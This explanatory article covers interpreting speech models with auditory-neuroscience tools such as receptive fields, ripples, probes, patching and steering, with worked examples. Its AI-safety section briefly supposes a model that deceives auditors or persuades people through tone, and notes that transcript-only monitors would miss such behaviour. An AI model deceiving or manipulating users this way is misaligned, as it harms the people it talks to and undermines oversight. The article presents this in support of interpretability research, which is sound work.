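# Interpreting speech and audio models with methods from auditory neuroscience

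## What does it mean to study a speech model as one studies hearing?

Speech and audio models are neural networks that take recorded sound as input and produce a transcript, an answer or new speech. Auditory neuroscience studies how the ear and the brain turn sound into something a listener can recognise and act on. Researchers in both fields face much the same problem, which is to explain how many small elements, whose activity is hard to interpret at first, turn sound into behaviour. Hearing researchers have spent decades working out what such elements respond to, and people who study speech models have borrowed many of their methods.

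Work of this kind can support three claims about a model: that it carries some information (say, that the speaker sounds hesitant), that it uses this information when it answers, and that it processes the sound as a brain would. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model may carry information that doesn't affect its answers, or use information in a way that no brain does.

### One sentence as sound

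The sentence "You're coming tomorrow" takes about 1.2 seconds to say. Speech models usually receive sound as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, so this sentence becomes about 19,000 numbers. These numbers form a waveform when plotted against time, which shows where the voice is loud and where it pauses, but not much else. A spectrogram is more useful. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each frequency carries in each slice. Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses slices of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. In the resulting picture, time runs from left to right, frequency runs upwards, and brightness shows energy.

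The words show up mainly as a pattern of bright bands and gaps. The throat and mouth resonate at certain frequencies, called formants, which shift as the tongue and lips move. The "k" in "coming" is a short silence followed by a burst of noise. The "m" is faint and low, and the "r" in "tomorrow" sharply lowers the third formant.

Other parts of the picture depend on who is talking. The vocal folds open and close roughly 120 times a second in a typical man and 200 in a typical woman. This rate largely determines the pitch a listener hears and sets the spacing of the fine horizontal stripes in the spectrogram. A longer vocal tract lowers all the formants.

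Prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality) extends across the whole sentence. Falling pitch at the end probably means the speaker is stating a fact, while rising pitch on "tomorrow" probably means the speaker is asking. Stress on "you're" suggests that somebody else is staying at home. A slow, flat delivery may suggest that the visit is unwelcome. A transcript shows the same three words in every case, perhaps with a question mark.

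No region of the spectrogram carries information about only the words, the speaker or the prosody. High pitch may mean a small speaker or an excited one, so a listener has to judge it against what is normal for that voice. Careful experiments therefore use matched-content contrasts, in which the same person says the same words and only the delivery differs.

### From the ear to the cortex

The cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, separates sound by frequency. Sound moves a membrane inside it, and high frequencies move the stiff end near the entrance most, while low frequencies move the far end most. Hair cells along the membrane convert the movement into electrical signals, which about 30,000 nerve fibres carry from each ear to the brainstem. Each fibre responds best to a narrow range of frequencies, so the nerve as a whole carries something like a spectrogram, with finer timing than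 a printed one.

Circuits in the brainstem compare signals from the two ears to locate a sound. In the midbrain, many neurons of the inferior colliculus respond best when loudness rises and falls at a particular rate, which matters for speech because syllables arrive about four or five times a second. The signal then passes through the thalamus to primary auditory cortex, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. Neighbouring neurons there still respond best to neighbouring frequencies, but many respond to combinations of frequency and time. Physiologists summarise this selectivity as a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), the pattern of frequencies and delays that best predicts a neuron's response. In the surrounding higher auditory cortex, some sites respond to classes of speech sound, such as consonants with a burst, and others to the rise and fall of pitch relative to the speaker's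 usual range. Signals also travel from cortex back down to the midbrain and even the cochlea.

Speech models resemble the auditory system at the input only where engineers designed them to. Whisper's spectrogram, for example, spaces its frequency channels to approximate human pitch perception. Other networks take in the raw waveform and learn their own filters. Experiments are needed to determine whether the later stages of a model resemble the later stages of hearing.

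### Two kinds of model

A speech encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, layer by layer. The large version of Whisper has 32 encoder layers, and each holds 1,280 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The sentence about tomorrow therefore produces about two and a half million values. Each of the 1,280 positions in a layer is called a unit, and a researcher can follow its activity over time as a physiologist follows a neuron's.

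Developers train encoders in two main ways. Whisper learned to transcribe from recordings paired with their text, with training adjusting both its encoder and an attached decoder to produce the right words. Meta's HuBERT and Microsoft's WavLM, both from 2021, learned from sound without text. Their training hides stretches of about a fifth of a second, and the network has to predict which of a few hundred categories of sound belongs at each hidden moment. A clustering program derives these categories from the recordings beforehand. WavLM's training also mixes noise or a second voice into some recordings, so the network has to keep track of the main speaker. Transcription doesn't directly reward an encoder for representing who is speaking or in what mood, whereas predicting hidden sound may well do so. Whisper still retains a good deal of this information.

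An audio language model joins an encoder of this sort to a language model that learned from text. A projector between them converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take as input. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced speaking style through several such systems. In one, Qwen2-Audio, the projector is a single linear map from lists of 1,280 numbers to lists of 4,096. A related model, Qwen2.5-Omni, has a more elaborate projector and also a speech generator. The two have nearly identical encoders and related language models, but only Qwen2.5-Omni was trained to produce speech, so comparing them is a fair, if imperfect, test of what that training changes.

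Commercial voice systems have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models, one to transcribe speech, one to compose a reply and one to read it out, and acknowledges that information could be lost in the process. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model but had to wait for the user to stop talking. GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. An update, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users in October and outside developers on 20 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

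Google launched Gemini 3.8 Live in September. It supports 97 languages, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*. Grok Voice 3.0 followed a month later (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...*). In China, ByteDance's Doubao assistant runs on a dedicated voice model, Seeduplex, which 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, counted among the leaders in July.

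Hardly any published interpretability research concerns these products, because outsiders can play sound to them and record the reply but cannot see the model's internal activity. Most of the research uses smaller models that anyone can download, such as the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. Results from these models may not carry over to the products. GPT-Live, for example, hands harder questions to a separate model in the background, so a study of the voice model alone would miss part of what shapes the answer.

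### Reading activity and changing it

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activity. Koduru and colleagues, for example, used recordings in which the same speakers say the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. For each recording, they averaged a layer's activity over time to get one list of numbers, *h*. The probe gives each style *k* a score, *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*, and picks the highest-scoring style. Training changes only the weights *w* and *b*, not the speech model. The team trained each probe on all speakers but one and tested it on the one left out, so that it could not succeed by memorising voices. In Whisper, accuracy rose from about 51% at the first encoder layer to about 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

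Chance is a weak baseline, because the 51% shows that style was already fairly easy to decode before the network had done much processing. Some of the difference between styles is present in the sound itself, since a whisper has no vocal-fold vibration and little energy. A network with random, untrained weights preserves much of this information in scrambled form, and a probe can often recover it. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network therefore shows how much of the score is due to training. Shuffling the labels addresses a different problem, which is that a probe with over a thousand weights per style can fit almost any labelling of a small set of recordings. If the researcher assigns the styles at random and repeats the whole procedure, accuracy on new recordings should drop to chance. If it stays higher, the procedure has a fault, such as copies of one recording in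 both the training and the test set. Repeated shuffles also show how much the score can vary by luck alone.

A probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. The probe is a classifier that the researcher adds to the model, and the model's later layers may not use the information it detects.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activity, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the output changes. Suppose an audio language model receives two recordings of "You're coming tomorrow", one spoken as a statement and one as a question. The researcher can copy one layer's activity from the run on the question into the run on the statement, which is called activation patching. If the model now responds to the statement as if it were a question, that layer's activity carried the difference and the rest of the model used it. A more targeted method,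 called steering, takes the average difference *v* between the layer's activity for questions and for statements and adds a multiple of it to the activity *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. The researcher can also scale *v* to length one and compute *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which removes the component of *h* along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. Any large enough change will disturb a network, so the effect should be compared with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

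In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tools to speech recognition, including probes, patching and the logit lens, which passes a model's intermediate activity through its output stage to see which words are already most likely. They identified specific interactions between the encoder and decoder that cause a transcription model to repeat itself.

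Neither method tests whether a model resembles the brain. That requires brain recordings. Researchers either try to predict the recordings from the model's activity (an encoding model) or check whether sounds that produce similar activity in the model also do so in the brain (representational similarity analysis).

### The question in AI safety

Interpretability, the effort to understand AI systems by looking inside them, matters to AI safety because behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers think of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and considers using that understanding to edit what a model knows, steer it and monitor it. Researchers developed the field's methods first on image classifiers and then on text models. Glazer and colleagues describe these methods as underexplored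 in speech recognition.

Voice raises problems that text does not, because a recording can reveal a speaker's identity, age, accent and emotional state regardless of the words. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* listed speaker identification as a risk of the company's first single-model voice system, along with "ungrounded inference", meaning conclusions about a speaker that the audio cannot support. Companies have since worked to make their models more sensitive to delivery. Google says in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that this model is better at recognizing pitch and pace. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, and it tests its voice models for emotional reliance. A monitor that reads only transcripts would miss a model answering a frightened caller differently from a calm one who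 used the same words, or persuading people through its tone.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for bringing neuroscience into this work. Most of its proposals involve copying something from the brain, such as its sensory systems or goals, but one is to use the tools of neuroscience to look inside artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues expect this to help auditors find harmful behaviour that outside testing would miss, and distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that deceives. Developers could then correct the mechanism at fault.

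Mineault and colleagues line up the methods of the two fields, and many of them turn out to be close relatives.

| In neuroscience | In AI interpretability |
|---|---|
| Tuning curves: vary one property of a stimulus in steps and record the response | The same procedure, applied to artificial units |
| Receptive fields and preferred stimuli | A search for the input that drives a unit hardest |
| Decoding a stimulus from neural activity | Probes |
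| Representational similarity analysis | Centered kernel alignment, a score for how similar two sets of activity are in overall geometry |
| Sparse coding: describing activity with a few active components | Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to do this for a model's activity |
| Stimulating or silencing neurons with electrodes or light | Removing, patching or steering activity |

The best example of interpretability research borrowing methods from neuroscience comes from vision. Researchers studying an image classifier found units that seemed to respond to curves. They showed these units artificial curves of varying angle and bend, plotted tuning curves much as a physiologist would for cells in visual cortex, and then built a small circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. Sound suits this approach at least as well as images do, whereas written text has no equally natural scale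 to vary. An experimenter can raise the pitch of a spoken "tomorrow" in small, exact steps without changing the word.

A model is also far easier to experiment on than a brain. Mineault and colleagues point out that biologists have recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons at once only in a tiny worm and in zebrafish; in mice, the most they have recorded at once is about a million. Functional MRI, the usual method in people, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point. Neurons are also noisy, so they respond somewhat differently each time the same sound is played. In an open speech model, a researcher can read every unit and connection without noise, play as many sounds as time allows, and delete a layer or replace the activity at one moment with the activity at another.

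The roadmap's main reservation stems from the same advantage. Much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to draw conclusions from partial, noisy recordings, and researchers with complete recordings have little need of it. Some of the most powerful remaining tools analyse recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back on itself over time. This feedback has no clear counterpart in transformers, the design behind most current models. Brains may even be easier to interpret in some respects, since neurons with similar preferences often sit side by side, while single units in language models mostly respond to a mix of unrelated things. Models can also hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing even when the model relies on that information. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful lessons, and they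 think that bringing ideas from AI interpretability to neuroscience is the more neglected opportunity.

These doubts are weaker for speech than for text. Besides ways of coping with noise, hearing research offers speech researchers long experience in deciding which sounds to play, which properties to hold constant and what a listener should be able to hear. Complete access to a model does not provide that experience.

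## Which sounds make a unit in a speech model respond?

Suppose a researcher plays "You're coming tomorrow" to a speech encoder and records one unit. The unit's activity jumps at the "k" sound in "coming" and again at the "t" in "tomorrow". It might be responding to high-frequency noise, which both consonants contain, or to any sudden sound after a silence. The researcher can't tell which from this sentence alone, because the noise and the sudden onset occur together. Physiologists have the same problem with auditory neurons, and their standard tool for addressing it is the spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF).

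### A weighted sum over frequencies and delays

The STRF treats a unit's activity as a weighted sum of the recent spectrogram. Let *s*(*f*, *t*) be the energy at frequency *f* and time *t*, and *r*(*t*) the unit's activity, both measured as deviations from their averages. Then

*r*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> Σ<sub>τ</sub> *w*(*f*, τ) *s*(*f*, *t* − τ)

where τ is a delay. A positive weight *w*(*f*, τ) means that energy at frequency *f* raises the unit's activity after a delay of τ, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The weights form a small picture, with delay on one axis and frequency on the other. A unit that responds to a burst after a silence would have positive weights at short delays and negative ones at slightly longer delays. For neurons, τ is never negative, since they can't respond to sound that hasn't arrived. Whisper's encoder takes in up to 30 seconds of sound at once,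 so a fit to one of its units would need negative delays as well.

The oldest way to find the weights is reverse correlation. As Klein, Simon and colleagues, in *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex*, describe it, the experimenter plays randomly varying sound, collects the stretch of spectrogram before each nerve impulse and averages these stretches. Units in a network have graded activity instead of impulses, so the researcher weights each stretch by the activity that went with it. (Psychologists apply the same averaging to listeners' judgements, such as how honest a voice sounds.)

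Substituting the weighted sum into this average shows why the method works:

⟨*r*(*t*) *s*(*f*, *t* − τ)⟩ = Σ<sub>*f*′</sub> Σ<sub>τ′</sub> *w*(*f*′, τ′) ⟨*s*(*f*′, *t* − τ′) *s*(*f*, *t* − τ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over time. In white noise, any two different points of the spectrogram vary independently, so the average of their product is zero. Only the term in which both points are the same remains, and it equals *w*(*f*, τ) times the variance of the noise. The response-weighted average spectrogram is therefore proportional to the STRF.

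With speech, the other terms don't vanish. Many frequencies rise and fall together with each syllable, and each moment resembles the one before it. A unit that responds to one frequency will then seem to respond to everything that tends to accompany it. To correct for this, the researcher arranges the spectrogram as a matrix *S*, with a row for each moment and a column for each combination of frequency and delay, and puts the unit's activity in a column *r*. *S*ᵀ*r* is then the response-weighted average (apart from a constant), and *S*ᵀ*S* contains the correlations within the sound. The formula that divides them out is

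*w* = (*S*ᵀ*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *S*ᵀ*r*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is zero or a positive number. Researchers who relate brain recordings to continuous speech often use this formula, and Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, published widely used software for such fits.

The formula includes λ because some patterns hardly ever occur in speech, such as one narrow band getting louder while its neighbours get quieter. With λ at zero, the formula multiplies the little evidence about those patterns, and any error in it, by a very large number. A larger λ limits this but also shrinks the weights. *Matching Pursuit Analysis of Auditory Receptive Fields' Spectro-Temporal Properties* points out that if λ is very large, the result goes back to the uncorrected average. Researchers usually choose λ by testing how well each candidate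 value predicts responses to sounds they left out of the fit. A network's activity contains no random noise, but λ is still useful because any part of the response that isn't a weighted sum disturbs the fit much as noise would.

A toy example illustrates the difference. The spectrogram has only two frequency bands, low and high, and two delays, now and one step ago. A hypothetical unit's response is *r*(*t*) = 2 · low(*t*) − high(*t* − 1). In the white noise, each band is randomly either above (+1) or below (−1) its average.

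When the low band is up now, the response is 1 if the high band was up one step ago and 3 if it was down. When the low band is down now, the response is −3 if the high band was up one step ago and −1 if it was down. Multiplying each response by the low band's present value and averaging gives (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. Doing the same with the high band's earlier value gives (1 − 3 − 3 + 1)/4 = −1. These match the true weights, and the other two averages are zero.

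In a sound more like speech, the two bands might have a correlation of 0.8 at any moment, and each band might have a correlation of 0.5 with its own value one step earlier and 0.4 with the other band's value one step earlier. The average for the high band at the current step then becomes 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, although the unit does not use that input.

| Input | True weight | Average, white noise | Average, speech-like sound | Corrected fit, λ = 0 | Corrected fit, small λ |
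|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band, now | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.60 |
| Low band, one step ago | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| High band, now | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| High band, one step ago | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.87 |

The uncorrected average for speech makes high frequencies appear to excite this unit and almost hides the suppression. The last column, which uses a λ equal to a tenth of the number of moments, understates the weights but shows the right pattern.

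### Ripples

White noise often fails to drive neurons in the higher auditory system, as Klein and colleagues note. Depireux, Simon and Shamma, in *Measuring the dynamics of neural responses in primary auditory cortex*, describe an alternative called the ripple, a broadband sound whose spectrum has evenly spaced peaks that drift up or down at a steady speed. Its energy follows

*s*(*x*, *t*) = sin 2π(Ω*x* + ω*t*)

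where *x* is frequency in octaves, Ω is the number of peaks per octave and ω is the number of times per second that each frequency swells and fades. Physiologists call Ω the spectral modulation and ω the temporal modulation. In the example that Depireux and colleagues draw, Ω is 0.6 cycles per octave and ω is 3 Hz (three times a second). The peaks are then about 1.7 octaves apart and slide downwards at five octaves per second.

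If a unit computes a weighted sum, its activity during a ripple will rise and fall at the ripple's rate. The size and timing of that response give one point on a map of the unit's sensitivity to all combinations of ω and Ω. A Fourier transform converts between the complete map and the STRF, so ripples and noise should lead to the same STRF. Klein and colleagues compared the two methods in the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetised ferrets and found very similar results.

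These rates correspond to what a listener hears in speech. Syllables produce temporal modulation at about 4 or 5 Hz, and the overall shape of the spectrum changes at around 10 Hz. The harmonics of a voice produce fine spectral modulation. In a woman's voice at 200 Hz, the harmonics are 200 Hz apart, which makes five peaks per kilohertz. When her pitch rises, their stripes on a spectrogram tilt upwards and spread apart. Loudness changes at several tens of hertz and above make a voice sound rough, as in a scream.

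The input format limits which loudness changes a model can pick up directly. Whisper's spectrogram has one slice every 10 milliseconds, so it can only represent loudness changes up to 50 Hz. Faster changes, which are heard as roughness, have to reach the network in some other form, perhaps as blurred harmonics. HuBERT and WavLM take in the waveform, so they don't have this limit.

### Networks in the recording rig

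Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019) made the most literal use of these methods on an artificial network in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*. They trained a network of 13 layers, each with 128 units, to recognise 18 kinds of animal and environmental sound from the raw waveform. It was right 45.1% of the time on new recordings, while guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Then, as they might in an experiment on an animal, they played it eight-second stretches of white noise whose loudness rose and fell at a fixed rate and recorded the response of every unit.

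For each rate, the team measured how closely a unit's activity synchronised with the changes in loudness (from 0 for no synchrony to 1 for perfect synchrony) and the unit's average activity. Physiologists use both measures because the auditory system shifts from signalling rates by the timing of activity to signalling them by its average level. Fibres in the auditory nerve follow the individual cycles of a tone up to about 4,000 Hz. Neurons in the cortex mostly synchronise with changes of around 10 Hz, but many signal faster rates by how often they fire.

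Units in the network's first two layers had no preferred modulation rate. By the fifth layer, the activity of many units synchronised with fast modulation, and the rates that units followed became slower in higher layers. Tuning of average activity to modulation rate was rare in the fifth layer and became common from the ninth. Koumura and colleagues compared the spread of preferred rates in each layer with published recordings from seven stages of the auditory system, from the nerve to the cortex. Lower layers best matched early stages, and higher layers best matched later ones.

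The untrained network had no tuning to modulation. Across 100 snapshots taken during training, the match to the auditory system rose with recognition accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.84). Across 39 networks of different designs, the correlation was 0.51. A network for speech sounds, with 12 layers of 64 units, gave similar results, although the correlation across designs was only 0.33.

The study's controls are its best feature. When the team shuffled the labels of the training sounds, the middle layers no longer resembled the auditory system. When they trained the network only to copy the waveform, the upper layers no longer resembled the cortex. The match in the lowest layers is weaker evidence, because physiologists have reported no tuning of average firing to modulation rate in the auditory nerve. On those measures, a layer without any tuning counted as a match, and the lowest layers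 resembled the nerve even before training. The network also failed to develop the sharp preference for a single frequency that auditory neurons inherit from the cochlea, so a resemblance in modulation tuning does not guarantee a resemblance in other respects.

The follow-up, *Human-Like Modulation Sensitivity Emerging through Optimization to Natural Sound Recognition* (Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa, 2023), tested detection by repeating six human listening experiments on four new 13-layer networks. In each trial, a listener hears two or three noises and picks the one whose loudness fluctuates. The threshold is the shallowest fluctuation that the listener detects about 71% of the time. To measure a network's threshold, the team averaged each unit's activity over time and trained a simple classifier on one layer. Thresholds from around the tenth layer were closest to human ones, though in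 networks for speech sounds the best match came from the eighth and ninth layers. Thresholds from untrained networks were not similar to human ones.

The researchers also trained networks on sounds whose loudness contours they had flattened. These networks still recognised everyday sounds well above chance, but their thresholds differed from people's. Networks trained on sounds that kept the natural contours but lost their fine structure had thresholds much closer to people's. Learning to recognise sounds is therefore not enough to produce human-like sensitivity, which seems to depend on the loudness patterns in the training sounds.

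The classifier in these experiments is a kind of probe, so the thresholds don't show what the network itself uses. They also depend on the kind of classifier. When Koumura and colleagues replaced it with a method that compared the activity over time with a template, the thresholds no longer resembled those of humans.

Pitch is more relevant to prosody. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained 400 networks to classify the pitch of 50-millisecond clips of speech and music in background noise into one of 700 values between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The input was a detailed simulation of 100 auditory nerve fibres. Most of the study concerns behaviour, but the team also ran simulated electrophysiology on the best networks with pure tones and complex tones made of different sets of harmonics.

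Units in the first layer responded to single frequencies. A unit that prefers 414 Hz will also respond to a voice at 207 Hz or 138 Hz, because one of the voice's harmonics falls on 414 Hz. Units in the last layer responded to a particular pitch whichever harmonics were present, even when the tone had no energy at the pitch itself. Shifting the harmonics so that they were unevenly spaced eliminated this tuning, as it does in pitch neurons in monkeys.

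Pitch tuning in the last layer is expected in a network trained to report pitch. These units also responded most strongly to tones with low-numbered harmonics, as do pitch-selective neurons in marmosets and pitch-sensitive regions in people. This preference is more informative because nobody trained the networks to have it. Much of it appears to come from the training sounds. Networks trained on artificial tones with most of their energy at high frequencies estimated pitch well from high harmonics and badly from low ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

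In another experiment, Saddler and colleagues removed nearly all timing information above 50 Hz from the simulated nerve. The networks became worse at judging pitch, and their pattern of errors became less like that of humans. Whisper's spectrogram also discards timing information above about 50 Hz, so its encoder may represent pitch differently from the human auditory system, but this is untested.

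### Filters that can be read directly

A designer can skip recording by building a network whose weights already look like STRFs. In *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (2017), Młynarski and McDermott built a two-layer model trained only to describe sounds efficiently. The first layer had to reconstruct a spectrogram from 128 patterns, each about 200 milliseconds long, using as few as possible at once. After training on speech, the patterns included single harmonics, stacks of harmonics, frequency sweeps and clicks. After training on environmental sounds, they included hisses but no harmonic stacks. A similar earlier model, in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012), learned patterns from speech that resembled the STRFs of midbrain neurons.

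The second layer's 100 units described which first-layer patterns tend to become strong together. Some grouped similar patterns, such as a set of high-frequency ones. Others responded in opposite directions to two groups of patterns. For example, one unit's response rose with clicks and fell with a steady harmonic. Młynarski and McDermott knew of no such opponent tuning in auditory neurons and offered it as a prediction for physiologists to test.

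In *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks*, Riad, Karadayi and colleagues (2021) inserted a layer of 64 filters between the spectrogram and the rest of a network, and constrained each filter to be a small patch of ripple. Training could change only four numbers per filter: its extent in time, its extent in frequency, and the frequency and direction of the ripple. A filter's temporal and spectral modulation rates can be calculated from these numbers, without testing it on sounds. Later layers receive only what the filters let through, so the filters give better evidence of what the network uses than a probe does, although later layers may still ignore any particular filter.

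The team trained such networks on several tasks, and the filters came out differently.

| | Detecting speech in a recording | Verifying who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of frequency sweeps | No preference | Slight preference for falling sweeps |
| Spectral modulation | Mostly low | Shifted away from the lowest values |
| Error with the ripple filters | 5.8% (meeting recordings) | 6.4% |
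| Error with filters learned from the waveform | 6.0% | 3.9% |

Only about 19% of the filters for speaker verification were in the lowest range of both temporal and spectral modulation, the smallest share of any task. A shift towards finer spectral detail makes sense if the harmonics and formants of a voice help to identify it. Riad and colleagues cite a consistent result from an experiment on human listeners, who misjudged the sex of female speakers more often when spectral modulations between three and seven cycles per kilohertz were removed. That range includes the harmonic spacing of a typical woman's voice.

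The error rates in the table limit what one can conclude. The ripple filters did slightly better at detecting speech than a strong alternative that learned its filters from the waveform. They did much worse at verifying speakers, so they must miss much of what distinguishes voices. Riad and colleagues suspect that harmonic structure is harder to learn through these filters.

They also describe the filters for human speech as very similar to the tuning of human auditory cortex. An earlier study had found preferred values there of about 0.4 cycles per octave and 16 Hz. Those values varied widely between sites, by 0.55 cycles per octave and 11 Hz, so a broad range of filters would have counted as similar.

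### What a weighted sum leaves out

An STRF is the best linear description of a unit, but it can still be a poor description. For example, suppose the unit in the toy case instead has an activity of 1 when the low band has just changed, in either direction, and 0 when it has stayed the same. In white noise, the low band is up in half of the active moments and down in the other half, so its average over those moments is zero. The same is true one step earlier. All four weights are therefore zero and the STRF is blank, even though the low band's current and previous values completely determine the unit's response. A unit that detects pitch movement in either direction could easily behave this way.

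A common improvement is to pass the weighted sum through a curve, such as one that turns negative values into zero. This predicts the responses of neurons significantly better than the sum alone, according to *Efficient Coding Approach Towards Non-Linear Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields* (2021). It wouldn't help here because the sum is always zero, so any curve would give a constant output.

Saddler and colleagues found units tuned to pitch in a trained network. A unit tuned to 200 Hz responds to a pure tone at 200 Hz and also to a mixture of the sixth to fourteenth harmonics, which has no energy below 1,200 Hz. The unit responds to the regular spacing of the harmonics, which no set of weights on single frequencies can express. A weighted sum with a positive weight on every harmonic of 200 Hz would respond to both sounds, but it would also respond to a lone tone at 1,400 Hz, which has a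 quite different pitch.

Młynarski and McDermott found a second-layer unit that seemed to distinguish male from female voices. The 25 sounds that drove it most strongly in one direction were all vowels spoken by men, and 23 of the 25 that drove it most strongly in the other direction were vowels spoken by women. The two groups were mixed together when plotted by frequency and time, and overlapped heavily when plotted by modulation rate. An STRF would probably describe this unit badly, because a frequency that is strong in one man's vowel is also strong in some woman's.

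Physiologists can detect such failures in several ways. The simplest is to predict the response to new sounds and measure how much of it the STRF accounts for. Another is to play two ripples separately and then together, since a weighted sum must respond to the pair with the sum of its two responses. A third is to measure the STRF again with a different kind of sound. The evidence from neurons is mixed on whether this changes the STRF. Klein and colleagues found close agreement between STRFs measured with different artificial sounds, whereas Młynarski and McDermott cite experiments in which natural sounds gave substantially different receptive fields. A careful study of a speech model would therefore fit its units on speech, fit them again on noise or ripples, and compare the results.

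### Larger speech models

All of these networks are small by current standards. The largest that Koumura and colleagues recorded from had 13 layers of 512 units, or about 6,700 units in total, while the encoder of the large Whisper model has about 41,000 units in 32 layers. No published study appears to have measured STRFs or modulation tuning in Whisper, HuBERT, WavLM or an audio language model.

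Researchers have examined these models with other tools. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) used probes to follow HuBERT and a related encoder, wav2vec 2.0, through training. The probes could read pitch, word stress and the boundaries between speech sounds from the low layers early in training. The identity of the speech sounds continued to develop throughout training, and in HuBERT it ended up in the upper-middle layers. *AudioSAE* (2026) split the activity of Whisper and HuBERT into sparse features. Neuroscientists have also started using speech models in place of STRFs. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) uses Whisper's activity to predict recordings from the surface of the brain, and treats receptive fields as the earlier approach.

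None of this work identifies which sounds a given unit responds to. A probe can show that pitch can be decoded from a low layer of HuBERT, but a unit in that layer might respond to the spacing of the harmonics, the lowest harmonic alone, or the loudness that often rises with pitch. The difference matters for claims about prosody, because a unit that responds to loudness would respond more to a louder voice even if the pitch stayed the same.

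Fitting an STRF to every unit is computationally practical. With 80 frequency channels and 30 delays, each STRF has 2,400 weights, and the matrix *S*ᵀ*S* is the same for every unit. If all units share one λ, the whole encoder requires only one matrix inversion. The fits would probably be good in the first layers and get worse higher up, where each unit can draw on the whole recording. Matched-content contrasts would show where this happens. For example, a researcher could fit a unit's STRF on ordinary speech, use it to predict the unit's responses to "You're coming tomorrow" with falling and with rising pitch, and then play both versions to the model. If the two responses differ much more than predicted, the unit is responding to something about the intonation that its STRF doesn't capture.

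## What if a unit's response depends on context or mixes several features?

A spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) describes a unit with one fixed set of weights on frequencies and delays. For the toy unit that responds to any change in the low band, up or down, these weights are all zero, because no fixed set describes its response. One way around this is to let the weights vary from moment to moment.

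### A receptive field for each moment

Menoua Keshishian, Nima Mesgarani and others introduced the dynamic STRF in 2020. It relies on networks of rectified linear units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Let *x* be the recent spectrogram, written as one long list of numbers. A network with a single hidden layer of such units computes

*y* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>* max(0, *u<sub>j</sub>* · *x*)

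where *u<sub>j</sub>* holds the weights of hidden unit *j* on the spectrogram and *v<sub>j</sub>* is that unit's weight on the output. For any particular sound, some hidden units have a positive input and pass it on unchanged. The others output zero and make no difference. Dropping them leaves

*y* = *w*(*x*) · *x*, where *w*(*x*) = Σ<sub>active *j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>* *u<sub>j</sub>*

This is exact. *w*(*x*) has one weight for each frequency and delay, so a researcher can draw it as an ordinary STRF. It stays the same until the sound changes enough to switch a hidden unit on or off. If the network has more layers, the researcher deletes the inactive units in each layer and multiplies the remaining weights together. The result equals the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software can calculate. If the hidden units have constant terms, the equation gains a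 constant too, and the weights no longer account for the whole output. Studies of this kind usually leave those terms out.

Two hidden units are enough to build the toy change detector:

*y* = ½ max(0, low(*t*) − low(*t* − 1)) + ½ max(0, low(*t* − 1) − low(*t*))

When the low band has just risen, only the first hidden unit is active, and the weights are ½ on the present value and −½ on the earlier one. When the band has just fallen, the signs reverse. The two cases are equally common in white noise, so their weights average to zero and the ordinary STRF is blank.

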